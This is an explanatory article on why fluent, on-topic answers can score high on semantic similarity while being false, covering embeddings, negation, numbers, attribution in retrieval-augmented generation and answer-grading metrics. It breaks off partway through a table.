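# Semantic Similarity and Truth: Why a Fluent, On-Topic Answer Can Still Be False

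## What is the difference between an answer that is close in meaning and one that is true?

Semantic similarity is the degree to which two texts have the same meaning. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) lists semantic search, question answering and the grading of short answers among its uses. A claim is true if things are the way it describes them, and an answer is truthful if its claims are true, whether or not the system that produced it meant to deceive anybody. Similarity and truth often go together, but a reply can mean almost the same as a correct answer and still be false, or be true and resemble the correct answer very little. Measuring similarity and reporting the result as accuracy can therefore be misleading.

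### One question, four replies

Suppose someone asks four AI systems whether lorries can use the Tarnwick Bridge, an invented bridge. Before the test, a person who knows the facts has written the correct answer: "Yes, the Tarnwick Bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2019." Researchers call this a reference answer, which is an answer that someone writes or approves in advance so that generated answers can be compared with it.

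- A paraphrase: "Yes. Lorries have been able to use the Tarnwick Bridge since 4 May 2019."
- A reply with one wrong date: "Yes, the Tarnwick Bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2016."
- A negation: "No, the Tarnwick Bridge did not open to lorries on 4 May 2019."
- A true reply in quite different words: "You can take a 40-tonne truck across now that the council has scrapped the weight limit."

The two false replies look most like the reference. The reply with the wrong date changes a single digit. The reply about the truck shares only the word "the" with the reference, leaves out the date, and adds a council and a weight limit.

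People can also rate these replies for similarity of meaning, regardless of wording. Cer and colleagues asked raters to score pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the two sentences are completely equivalent, a 4 that only unimportant details differ, a 3 that some important information differs or is missing, and a 1 that the sentences only share a topic. The paraphrase gets a 5. The wrong date probably gets a 3 or a 4, depending on how important the rater considers the year. The truck might get a 2 or a 3. So even a careful rater who follows the scale exactly could score a false reply above a true one. Software that computes similarity is designed to reproduce such ratings.

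### Two texts, or a text and the world

Similarity is a relation between two texts, while truth is a relation between a text and the world. This view of truth is close to Aristotle's definition, that to speak truly is to say of what is that it is. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the sixth-century commentator Philoponus, who compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which depends on both the shoe and the foot. Measuring similarity is like comparing two shoes. A shoe half a size smaller than one that fits closely resembles it but may not fit.

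A little notation makes the point sharper. The truth conditions of a sentence are the conditions under which it would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) treats what a sentence expresses as a set *p* of such conditions, and writes *a* for the way things actually are. Then

*p* is true if and only if *a* ∈ *p*.

A similarity score has the form sim(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are texts. There is no place in it for *a*.

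The coherence theory of truth conflicts with this starting point. Its proponents, many of them British idealists of the early twentieth century, held that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, which makes truth a relation between contents rather than between contents and the world. Even on this view, similarity would not be a test of truth, because a belief must fit the whole system, and a sentence can closely resemble one belief in the system while contradicting it, as the negated reply does.

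Suppose that an inspector finds a crack in the Tarnwick Bridge and the council bans lorries starting tomorrow. "Lorries can use the bridge" is true today and false tomorrow. Its similarity to every other text is the same on both days, because neither the sentence nor the meanings of its words have changed. Adding a date avoids the objection that the sentence expresses something different each day because it tacitly refers to the present. The inspector's findings affect whether "lorries can use the bridge on 1 March" is true without changing what it means.

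Similarity is also symmetric, so the score for *x* and *y* is the same in either order. *SemEval-2012 Task 6* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2012) built this into the research task from the start and contrasted it with entailment, in which one text, if true, makes another true. Entailment has a direction. In the paper's example, a car is a vehicle, but a vehicle is not necessarily a car. If one text says "lorries can use the bridge" and another says "lorries cannot use the bridge", one of them is false, but their similarity is a single number for the pair, so it cannot show which.

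A similarity score that penalises contradictions still doesn't show which statement is true. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing together with language models, uses a similarity scale from 0 to 10 on which contradictory statements get 0 to 2. The two sentences about lorries would rightly score very low on that scale. The low score would be good evidence that they conflict, but somebody would still have to ask the council to learn which one to believe.

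Similarity comes in degrees, while a specific claim with one wrong detail is simply false. Some false claims are still better than others, and philosophers call what makes them better truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" is much closer to the truth than "nine billion", but both are false, and someone who needs the number gets the wrong one either way. Truthlikeness also differs from similarity to a true text, because it depends on how far a claim is from the facts. The reply that the bridge opened in 2016 is three years out, and whether that matters depends on why the person asked. It hardly matters to a driver at the bridge today, but it could decide the case for a lawyer dealing with an accident there in 2017.

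### When similarity does guarantee truth

A reply is guaranteed to be true if the reference answer is true and the reply is true under exactly the same conditions. In the notation above, if *p* and *q* are the same set and *a* is in *p*, then *a* is in *q*. This is why the paraphrase about the bridge is safe, and why grading against reference answers works at all.

The guarantee also covers any reply that the reference entails, even if the two are not equivalent. "The bridge opened to lorries in 2019" gives less detail than the reference and adds nothing to it. The guarantee does not cover every reply that entails the reference. "The bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2019, after repairs costing £3 million" does so, but it adds a claim about money that could be wrong. It is hard to distinguish these two replies with a symmetric score. Under the instructions in *MindCopilot*, entailment in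 either direction scores "usually 7–9", so a reply that safely omits a detail can receive the same mark as one that adds an unchecked detail.

A nearly equivalent reply does not inherit most of the guarantee, because the guarantee rests on the two texts being true under identical conditions. If those conditions differ, there are situations in which one text is true and the other false, and the actual world may be one of them. Some philosophers measure the distance between two propositions by the size of this region of disagreement. A small region might make an error less likely if we knew something about where the actual world tends to lie, but its size alone does not determine whether the actual world is inside it. The wrong date is a harder case, because the bridge cannot have first opened to lorries in both 2016 and 2019. The reply and the reference therefore cannot both be true under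 any conditions, even though a human reader finds the two sentences very alike.

Sampling more answers does not fix the mismatch between similarity and truth. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) considers ways to estimate how often a language model will get a given question wrong. One candidate is to sample many answers and average their dissimilarity from the reference answer. As the number of samples grows, this average converges to the expected dissimilarity, not the error rate. The two differ when wrong answers are close in meaning to the reference or correct ones are far from it.

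An evaluator could accept only answers that are fully equivalent to the reference. *FactCorrector* (2026) includes a prompt that sets this standard for a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is acceptable. With the reference "She bought a red car yesterday", the prompt tells the judge to reject "She bought a car yesterday" because the colour is missing. The rejection is correct as a test of equivalence but not as a test of truth, because the rejected sentence must be true if the reference is. The same rule would also reject the reply about the 40-tonne truck.

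All of this assumes a true reference. If the reference is false, a perfect paraphrase of it is false as well, and the better the match the more certain the error. An answer key from before astronomers demoted Pluto gives the number of planets as nine. A system that answers "nine" today agrees with the key completely and is wrong, while one that answers "eight" loses the mark. (What changed was the definition of "planet" and not the solar system, but the effect on the key is the same.)

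Evaluators handle this risk in different ways, and the names of their scores do not always show which. *EmbGen* (2026) has a model judge rate "factual accuracy", but the instructions define this as agreement with the reference answer and forbid the judge to use any facts about the world. This makes the grading more consistent, but the score measures accuracy only as far as the references are right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives its judge a "World Knowledge Override", with stringent criteria, for answers that contradict the reference. The judge can then accept a correct answer when the reference is wrong, but the grading relies on the judge's own knowledge of the world.

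### On topic, supported, true

In ordinary use, nobody has prepared a reference answer, but the system often has documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. The answer may include citations.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as a link from a statement to a document that supports it. A source supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for this by putting "According to this source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. In one example, a passage gives the musician George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as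 November 1968. The passage supports the claim that he was 25 at the release, because the listener can work out his age from the dates. Rashkin and colleagues instruct raters of news summaries not to consider whether the source is correct or trustworthy. They regard the quality of the source as important but leave it to a separate evaluation.

People often confuse three questions about a reply, namely whether it is on topic, whether its source supports it, and whether it is true. Being on topic is the weakest of these tests. All four replies about the bridge pass it, including the two false ones. A reply can also be true and supported by its source but off topic. If somebody asks about lorries and the system correctly copies the bridge's year of construction from a guidebook, the person still does not know whether to drive across.

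Support and truth are also independent. Suppose the system has retrieved one page of a guidebook that reads: "The Tarnwick Bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2019. It is 310 metres long." The date is right, but the length is a misprint for 301 metres.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the guidebook** | "The bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2019." | "The bridge is 310 metres long." The system has copied the misprint. |
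| **Not supported by the guidebook** | "The bridge has two lanes." It does, but the page does not mention lanes. | "Lorries pay a toll of £12." There is no toll, and the page mentions none. |

The toll is a fabricated claim, a specific detail that the system made up and that no source it was given supports. Checking the reply against the guidebook can catch it. The same check cannot catch the misprint, because the reply accurately reports what the page says.

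When given false data, models repeat it about as faithfully as true data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models factual, fictional and deliberately counterfactual versions of structured data to turn into sentences. A model judge rated how faithfully the sentences matched the data on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 32,832 outputs, the counterfactual versions scored only 0.049 lower than the factual ones. A second judge found a larger gap of 0.177, which is still small on that scale.

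Sentences in the opposite cell, true but unsupported, also occur in practice. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries written by language models. On average, about 9% of a model's sentences did not follow from the document alone but did follow once the annotators added outside knowledge. In one case the document mentioned the golfer Jack Nicklaus's green jackets and the summary mentioned his Masters titles. The summary is right, but only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket can tell. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in their own category, separate from those that contradict the document and those that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports. Their definitions assume that the document never conflicts with the facts, which is a reasonable simplification for sorting summaries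 but does not cover errors in the document itself, such as the guidebook's misprint.

A true claim can even contradict its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that silently correct the documents they summarise. In one example from its labelling guide, the document gives 2 + 2 as 5 and the summary reads "A study confirmed that 2+2=4". The arithmetic is right, but the summary is false as a report of the study, which did not confirm that. Whether the summary is an improvement depends on whether the reader wanted the correct sum or an accurate account of the document.

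The usual vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Because either condition is enough, the term covers three of the four cells in the table. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (adherence to the input). A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted errors of factuality or of faithfulness.

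Real answers are harder to sort because they usually contain several claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, scores an answer as correct if it contains the expected content, and separately assesses whether the retrieved evidence supports its claims. An answer can therefore be scored as correct even if it adds unsupported claims, while one that stays within the evidence can be scored as incorrect, for instance because it states that information is missing when the question was answerable. A reply that gives the right opening date for the Tarnwick Bridge, the misprinted length and the invented toll falls into three cells of the table, and a single score for the whole reply cannot show which claim belongs in which cell.

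## What does a semantic similarity score measure?

Most software that scores semantic similarity compares lists of numbers, called embeddings, rather than comparing words directly. A neural network called an embedding model assigns each text an embedding, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The score for two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

### From a text to a cosine

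The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. A series of layers then adjusts each token's list based on the tokens around it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Many models then average these lists to get one embedding for the whole text. The embedding is the same length for a four-word reply as for a full page, often around a thousand numbers.

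It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. For two embeddings **u** and **v**, the cosine similarity is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where ‖**u**‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

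Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first two stand for the topic, and the third is positive if the sentence affirms something and negative if it denies it.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the first text |
|---|---|---|
| "Lorries can use the bridge." | (3, 2, 0.5) | 1 |
| "Lorries cannot use the bridge." | (3, 2, −0.5) | 12.75 / 13.25 = 0.96 |
| "Trucks may drive across." | (2, 3, 0.5) | 12.25 / 13.25 = 0.92 |

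The negation scores higher than the paraphrase. The negation flips the sign of the third number, which lowers the sum at the top of the formula by only 0.5 because that number is small. The paraphrase keeps the sign but shifts the emphasis between the two large topic numbers, which lowers the sum by 1.

In a real embedding, features like bridges or "not" are spread over many numbers, and each number contributes to many features. We therefore need to measure whether a real model behaves like the toy one.

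### Matching token by token

A single embedding for a whole sentence loses detail. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, keep a separate embedding for every token instead, and evaluators still use their method. It matches each token of the reference *x* to the most similar token of the candidate text *y*, and the other way round:

- Recall: *R* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)
- Precision: *P* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)
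- Combined score: *F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens. Recall is low if the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision is low if it adds something. The method improved on counting shared words. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", two older metrics give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues set out to fix this mistake. Across 363 translation and image-captioning systems, their scores agreed better with human judgements than existing metrics did.

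Under this scheme, adding a negation still lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the reference is "the bridge is open", the candidate is "the bridge is not open", identical words match at 1, and the best match for "not" scores 0.4. Recall is then 1, precision is 4.4/5 = 0.88, and *F*₁ is 0.94. (In practice, the identical words match a little less well because "not" changes the context of its neighbours.) Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. This should help with an unusual name or date, but "not" is one of the most common words in English, so it would usually count for even less.

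Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues compute the average score *b* of a million randomly paired sentences, replace *R* with (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), and do the same for the other two scores. This spreads the scores out without changing their order.

### The human ratings behind the scores

Researchers judge embedding models partly by how well their scores agree with human ratings on the 0 to 5 scale that Cer and colleagues used. Sentences that are "roughly equivalent" but differ in something important still get a 3, which becomes 0.6 when researchers convert the scale to run from 0 to 1. *MedSTS* (2018) applies the same scale to sentences from clinical records, with two clinical experts as raters. On that scale, two prescriptions that differ only in the dose could still get a 3.

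The scale also leaves raters to decide what matters. *C-STS* (2023) describes an ordinary rating as a weighted sum,

*w*₁ sim₁ + *w*₂ sim₂ + … , with weights that add up to 1,

where each sim is the similarity of the sentences in one respect, such as the place or the number of people. Each rater chooses the weights, and nobody records them. Someone who cares about the year and someone who cares about the bridge can give the same pair quite different scores without either being careless. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) collected 15 new ratings per pair and found wide disagreement on some of them, so an average of 3 may mean that everybody chose 3 or that the raters split.

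People notice when two sentences contradict each other, but they don't regard them as dissimilar. The best evidence is SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs that *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) used to test language software. Ten people judged each pair twice, once for how related the meanings were, on a 5-point scale, and once for whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other. The pair "The young boys are playing outdoors and the man is smiling nearby" and "There is no boy playing outdoors and there is no man smiling" scored 3.6 for relatedness. The table combines the two halves of the dataset and shows the distribution of relatedness scores in each category.

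| Average relatedness | Contradiction | Entailment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 2–3 | 8% | 0% | 22% |
| 3–4 | 70% | 5% | 49% |
| 4–5 | 22% | 95% | 12% |

In SICK, contradictory pairs are generally rated as more related than pairs that neither entail nor contradict each other, and more than a fifth of them are in the top band. These ratings are correct because the raters were judging relatedness, and a denial is closely related to what it denies. But software that predicted the ratings perfectly would give many contradictions a high score. SICK is somewhat artificial, because its makers produced most of the contradictions by adding a negative word. One team detected 86.4% of the contradictions just by looking for such words.

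### Closer to its own negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how eight recent general-purpose embedding models and two older ones handle negation. The study used the STS Benchmark, a set of English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each pair, a program negated the first sentence by adding or removing a word such as "not". Cao then compared the first sentence's cosine similarity to its partner with its cosine similarity to its own negation.

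People rated one pair of sentences, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96, meaning almost completely equivalent. The model gte-base compared the first sentence with this paraphrase and with the first sentence's negation, and scored them 0.82 and 0.94. Of the nine models Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

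Over the whole collection, the result depended on how similar the partner was:

| Human similarity of the pair | Result, averaged over models |
|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | The negation was closer in 99% of cases |
| 0.2–0.6 | Much the same |
| 0.6–0.8 | The negation was closer in 52% |
| 0.8–1 | The partner was closer in 77% |

The 99% in the lowest band is not a failure, because partners there are about something else or share only a topic, and a sentence surely has more in common with its own negation. The top band matters more because partners there mean nearly the same as the sentence, yet the negation was still closer in almost a quarter of cases. Cao concludes from the fourth band, where the two sets of scores overlap most, that the models score a negated sentence as roughly similar in meaning to the original. The SICK raters gave contradictions about the same level of similarity.

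A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most models produced cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while models in the E5 family produced cosines between 0.6 and 1. These models are usually tested by how well their scores correlate with human ratings, which only requires the scores and ratings to rise and fall together. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean that two texts closely agree in one model, and that they are about different topics in another.

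Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examines in detail a weakness in Cao's comparison. A negation keeps nearly all the words of a sentence, while a paraphrase replaces many of them. The negation may therefore score higher because the model responds to wording, not because it has no information about negation. Frias measured word overlap as the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

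Frias therefore built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap with the original. Models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, where 0.5 is chance. When the reversals shared many words with the original and the paraphrases few, 13 of 18 combinations of model and task had an AUROC of exactly 0, meaning every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. With overlap held equal at about 0.72, the two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten pairs of each kind, and the interval around the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1. The results are still evidence against the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation at all.

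This is limited comfort in practice, because nobody matches the wording of real texts in advance. Frias also audited software meant to raise an alarm if rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The alarm was set to go off when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60, but it never did, because all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

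Similar wording does not explain every case either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about additional funding. This hardly affects the meaning, and the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. Both edits leave nearly all the words in place, but the harmless one lowers the score more. This is one example from one model, but it also shows how little one word can count in a long sentence.

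### Why training has this effect

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar representations. This works well for "lorry" and "truck", but "open" and "closed" also occur in similar contexts, since people use both to describe bridges, shops and accounts. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace this problem to the distributional hypothesis, the principle of learning meaning from context that the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. In an embedding model called MPNet, "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

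Later training often reinforces the effect. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that each text lies closer to its partner than to other texts, which often come from randomly chosen pairs. Few of those other texts will be about the same bridge and say the opposite, so the model can usually find the right partner by topic alone, and this training does little to teach it more.

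This is mostly desirable for a search engine. Someone who asks whether lorries can use the Tarnwick Bridge needs the council's page about lorries, whether the answer is yes or no. A model that placed the page far from the query because the answer was no would be a worse search tool. Cao notes that the leading benchmark for embedding models consists largely of retrieval, classification and clustering tasks, all of which depend heavily on topic. Developers who compete on it therefore have a strong incentive to produce embeddings in which topic dominates.

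### Swapped names and numbers

Many false answers contain no negation but give the wrong person or figure. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) combined 50 people called John, such as John Adams and John Hamm, with ten relationships to make 500 short phrases. Similarity scores between phrases about different Johns overlapped considerably with scores between phrases about the same John, so no threshold separated the two groups cleanly.

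Embedding models do even worse with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the wrong one gives her 5%. A model passed if it scored the right answer as more similar to the question. Thirteen models passed 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models did somewhat better than the others, at 56% against 51%. Number format also mattered, with accuracy at 62% for figures such as 0.5 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues point out that blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 can appear in almost identical sentences, although the second may be an emergency.

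A test on Wikipedia edits seems at first to show the opposite. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) collected pairs of nearly identical sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact. The edit changed a number in 61% of the test cases and a name in 21%. They paraphrased both sentences of each pair by translating them into German and back, then used each paraphrase to search 41,888 sentences by cosine similarity. The sentence that contradicted the paraphrase ranked above the one that agreed with it in only 1.2% of searches.

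Embeddings seem to register whether the same number occurs in both texts, but not reliably how large it is, which would reconcile the two results. Banerjee and Usbeck kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word, so the agreeing sentence always contained the same figures as the search text. In the test by Deng and colleagues, neither 20% nor 5% appears in the question, and the model would have to represent that 20 is more than 15. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) supports this reading. Closeness in value predicted the similarity of two numbers better than shared characters and shared tokens did in only five of the models tested. For the rest, numbers that looked alike often had closer embeddings than numbers of nearly the same size.

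Even in the Wikipedia test, the sentence with the wrong fact generally ranked close behind the right one. On the ranking measure that Banerjee and Usbeck used, a sentence in second place scores 0.63, and the contradicting sentences, ranked among nearly 42,000 candidates, averaged 0.54. A reply that moves the opening of the Tarnwick Bridge to 2016 would probably score below one with the right year but still far above most other texts, so the difference helps only if both replies are available to compare.

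### Is the information missing, or does it count for too little?

Later processing can't recover negation from an embedding that contains no trace of it. If the trace is small, as in the three-number example, giving it more weight should be enough. Doubling the third number in that example lowers the negation's score from 0.96 to 0.86 and leaves the paraphrase's at 0.93, which correctly ranks the paraphrase above the negation.

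Cao's repair does this for real embeddings without changing the model. It starts from triples of a text *t*, a paraphrase *p* and a negation *n*. Since a cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the list, it is possible to calculate how much the *k*-th number helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation:

*v*ₖ = *t*ₖ*p*ₖ / (‖**t**‖ ‖**p**‖) − *t*ₖ*n*ₖ / (‖**t**‖ ‖**n**‖).

Cao averages this over many triples, divides by the largest average, and gives the *k*-th number the weight

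*w*ₖ = exp(*a* *v̄*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*a* *v̄*ᵢ).

If *a* is 0, all weights are equal and the cosine is unchanged. A larger *a* gives more weight to the numbers that help with negation. In the three-number example, the second topic number helps more than the third only because of how the paraphrase is worded. Averaging over many triples is essential because such accidents should tend to cancel, while the effect of negation remains.

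With the new weights, the recent models ranked a close paraphrase above the negation in 82% of cases on the STS Benchmark, up from 77%. The gain was larger on a harder test in which the model must choose the right paraphrase from three sentences with negations and antonyms. Weights learned from 200 examples of that kind raised accuracy on this test from 59% to 74% (chance is 33%), while weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about two points. Correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark fell by about one point. Cao recommends keeping the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic, so users have to know in advance whether their task does.

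The success of such a simple adjustment suggests that much of the information is present. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, reach a similar conclusion for models that compare texts with pictures. A search for "no umbrella" should rank pictures without umbrellas above those with them. CLIP, a model of this type, got such comparisons right about 12% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Alshehri and colleagues split the query's embedding into a part that comes from the concept and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the figure to 66%. For "neither A nor B", however, the remainder pointed the wrong way, so amplifying it did not help. At least in these models, the presence of the information therefore seems to depend on the kind of sentence.

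The alternative is to train the embedding model further. Truong and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedging for each of about 31,000 sentences. "Hedging" means expressing doubt, as in "I will probably go to school". They then trained MPNet to place each sentence *q* close to a hedged version *p*⁺ and far from the negated versions *p*⁻, by minimising

−log [ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) / (exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁻))) ].

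The similarity score for "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the score for "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, the model ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 41% of pairs, up from 8%, where chance is 25%.

This training reduced performance on other tasks more than re-weighting did. The model's average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and on clustering from 43.7 to 36.9. Classification improved, especially of opinions, and the average over all 56 general datasets fell by less than two points. When Truong and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3-8B, similar training, it also improved on the negation tests, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75 to 67. The training also treats "I will probably go" and "I will go" as close in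 meaning, even though the first can be true when the second is false.

Some of this trade-off may come from the cosine itself. A hundred sentences could each give a different opening year for the same bridge. They would all contradict one another, but their embeddings could not all point in opposite directions. The average pairwise cosine among *k* embeddings is never below −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred. Contradictions must therefore share their range of scores with other kinds of sentence pairs. They look like paraphrases if they score near 1, but if they score near 0 they look like unrelated texts and a search engine will miss them.

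Banerjee and Usbeck get round this by adding a second quantity to the cosine, which they call the clash. Their model describes each text by a set of *n* slots. For each slot *c* there is a number *a*, between 0 and 1, for how far the text commits itself on that point, and a short list of numbers *v* for what it commits itself to. The clash between texts *q* and *d* is

*K* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*q*) *a*(*d*) ‖*v*(*q*) − *v*(*d*)‖²,

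summed over the slots. It is large only if both texts take a position on the same point and the positions differ. Two paraphrases can then have no clash with each other while both clash with a third text. In the Wikipedia test, where the aim was to find contradictions, the combined score put the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one in 40% of searches, up from 1.2%. That still leaves 60% in the wrong order. The trained slots turned out to record mainly which numbers a sentence contains, with no regard to their size, so a text that rounds 1,250 to 1,200 clashes with the original about as much as one that gives 9,000.

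## Do similarity scores rank correct answers above false ones?

Similarity scores rank correct answers above false ones only slightly more often than chance when the false answers are well made. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers of known quality and checked how often a score ranked the better one first. BERTScore, the token-matching method of Zhang and colleagues, did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarity scores do better on ordinary wrong answers and can often show which of two systems is more accurate, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular answer is true.

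### Eight kinds of answer

Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes. Suppose somebody asks for three European cities and the reference answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid". The classes run from best to worst, with the first three tied:

1. Exact: "Paris, Rome and Madrid."
2. Equivalent: "Madrid, Paris and also Rome."
3. Alternative: "Vienna, Oslo and Prague."
4. True addition: "Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals."
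5. Partial: "Paris and Rome."
6. False addition: "Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all on the coast."
7. Invalid: "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo."
8. Contradictory: "Paris, Rome and Madrid are not in Europe."

The dataset has 8,827 examples. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from three collections, ranging from primary school to undergraduate level, and turned them into open questions. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the answers under a separate instruction for each class. For a false addition, it had to keep the whole reference answer and add one short piece of incorrect or unsupported information. Two annotators then relabelled 1,638 examples, one person per example. Their agreement with the machine's labels was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The disagreements tended to be between classes close together in the order.

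The table gives results on the 7,827 examples the researchers kept for testing. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. CAP, the researchers' own method, uses entailment.

| Score | Better answer first, all pairs | True addition above false addition | Alternative above invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 34.8% | 36.8% |
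| BERTScore | 56.2% | 30.9% | 57.2% |
| COMET | 61.1% | 41.6% | 61.0% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

The first column includes easy pairs, such as an exact copy against a contradiction. The second is more worrying, because BERTScore gave the answer with the false addition a higher score about 69% of the time. Length may explain some of this, because extra words lower BERTScore's precision, so true additions would score lower if they were longer than the false ones. BLEU's low figures may be partly due to ties, which count as misses and occur because a short answer often shares no words with its reference.

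Similarity scores show the same weakness on longer professional texts. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had seven models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the studies whose results each one combined. It then negated the factual claims in every abstract and had the models write the conclusions again. Model judges compared both sets with the published conclusions. They gave the conclusions from the real abstracts an average of 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the model, and those from the negated abstracts about 1. BERTScore hardly changed, at 0.84 to 0.86 with the real abstracts and 0.84 to 0.85 with the negated ones. For five of the seven models, the false conclusions had slightly higher BERTScores, although these differences are within the margin of error.

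### What a reference answer cannot settle

CAP, short for Context-Aware Precision, does better because entailment has a direction. A small language model first combines the question with the reference answer into one statement, and the question with the reply into another. A second model then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither, which researchers call "neutral". For statements *x* and *y*, the score in one direction is

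*D*(*x* → *y*) = *P*(entailment) + 0.3 *P*(neutral),

and the whole score for a reference *g* and a reply *p* is

CAP = 0.85 *D*(*g* → *p*) + 0.15 *D*(*p* → *g*).

In the invented Tarnwick Bridge example, the reference is "Yes, the Tarnwick Bridge opened to lorries on 4 May 2019", and we assume that the entailment model is always certain and right. The reply "No, the Tarnwick Bridge did not open to lorries on 4 May 2019" contradicts the reference in both directions, so both values of *D* are 0 and so is CAP. The partial reply "The bridge opened to lorries in 2019" follows from the reference, so *D* = 1 in that direction. The reference does not follow from the reply, which omits the day and month, so the other direction is neutral and *D* = 0.3. CAP is then 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. The table adds other replies and the average that Yotkova and colleagues measured for each class.

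| Reply | Reference → reply | Reply → reference | CAP | Measured average for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | Entails | Entails | 1 | 0.85 |
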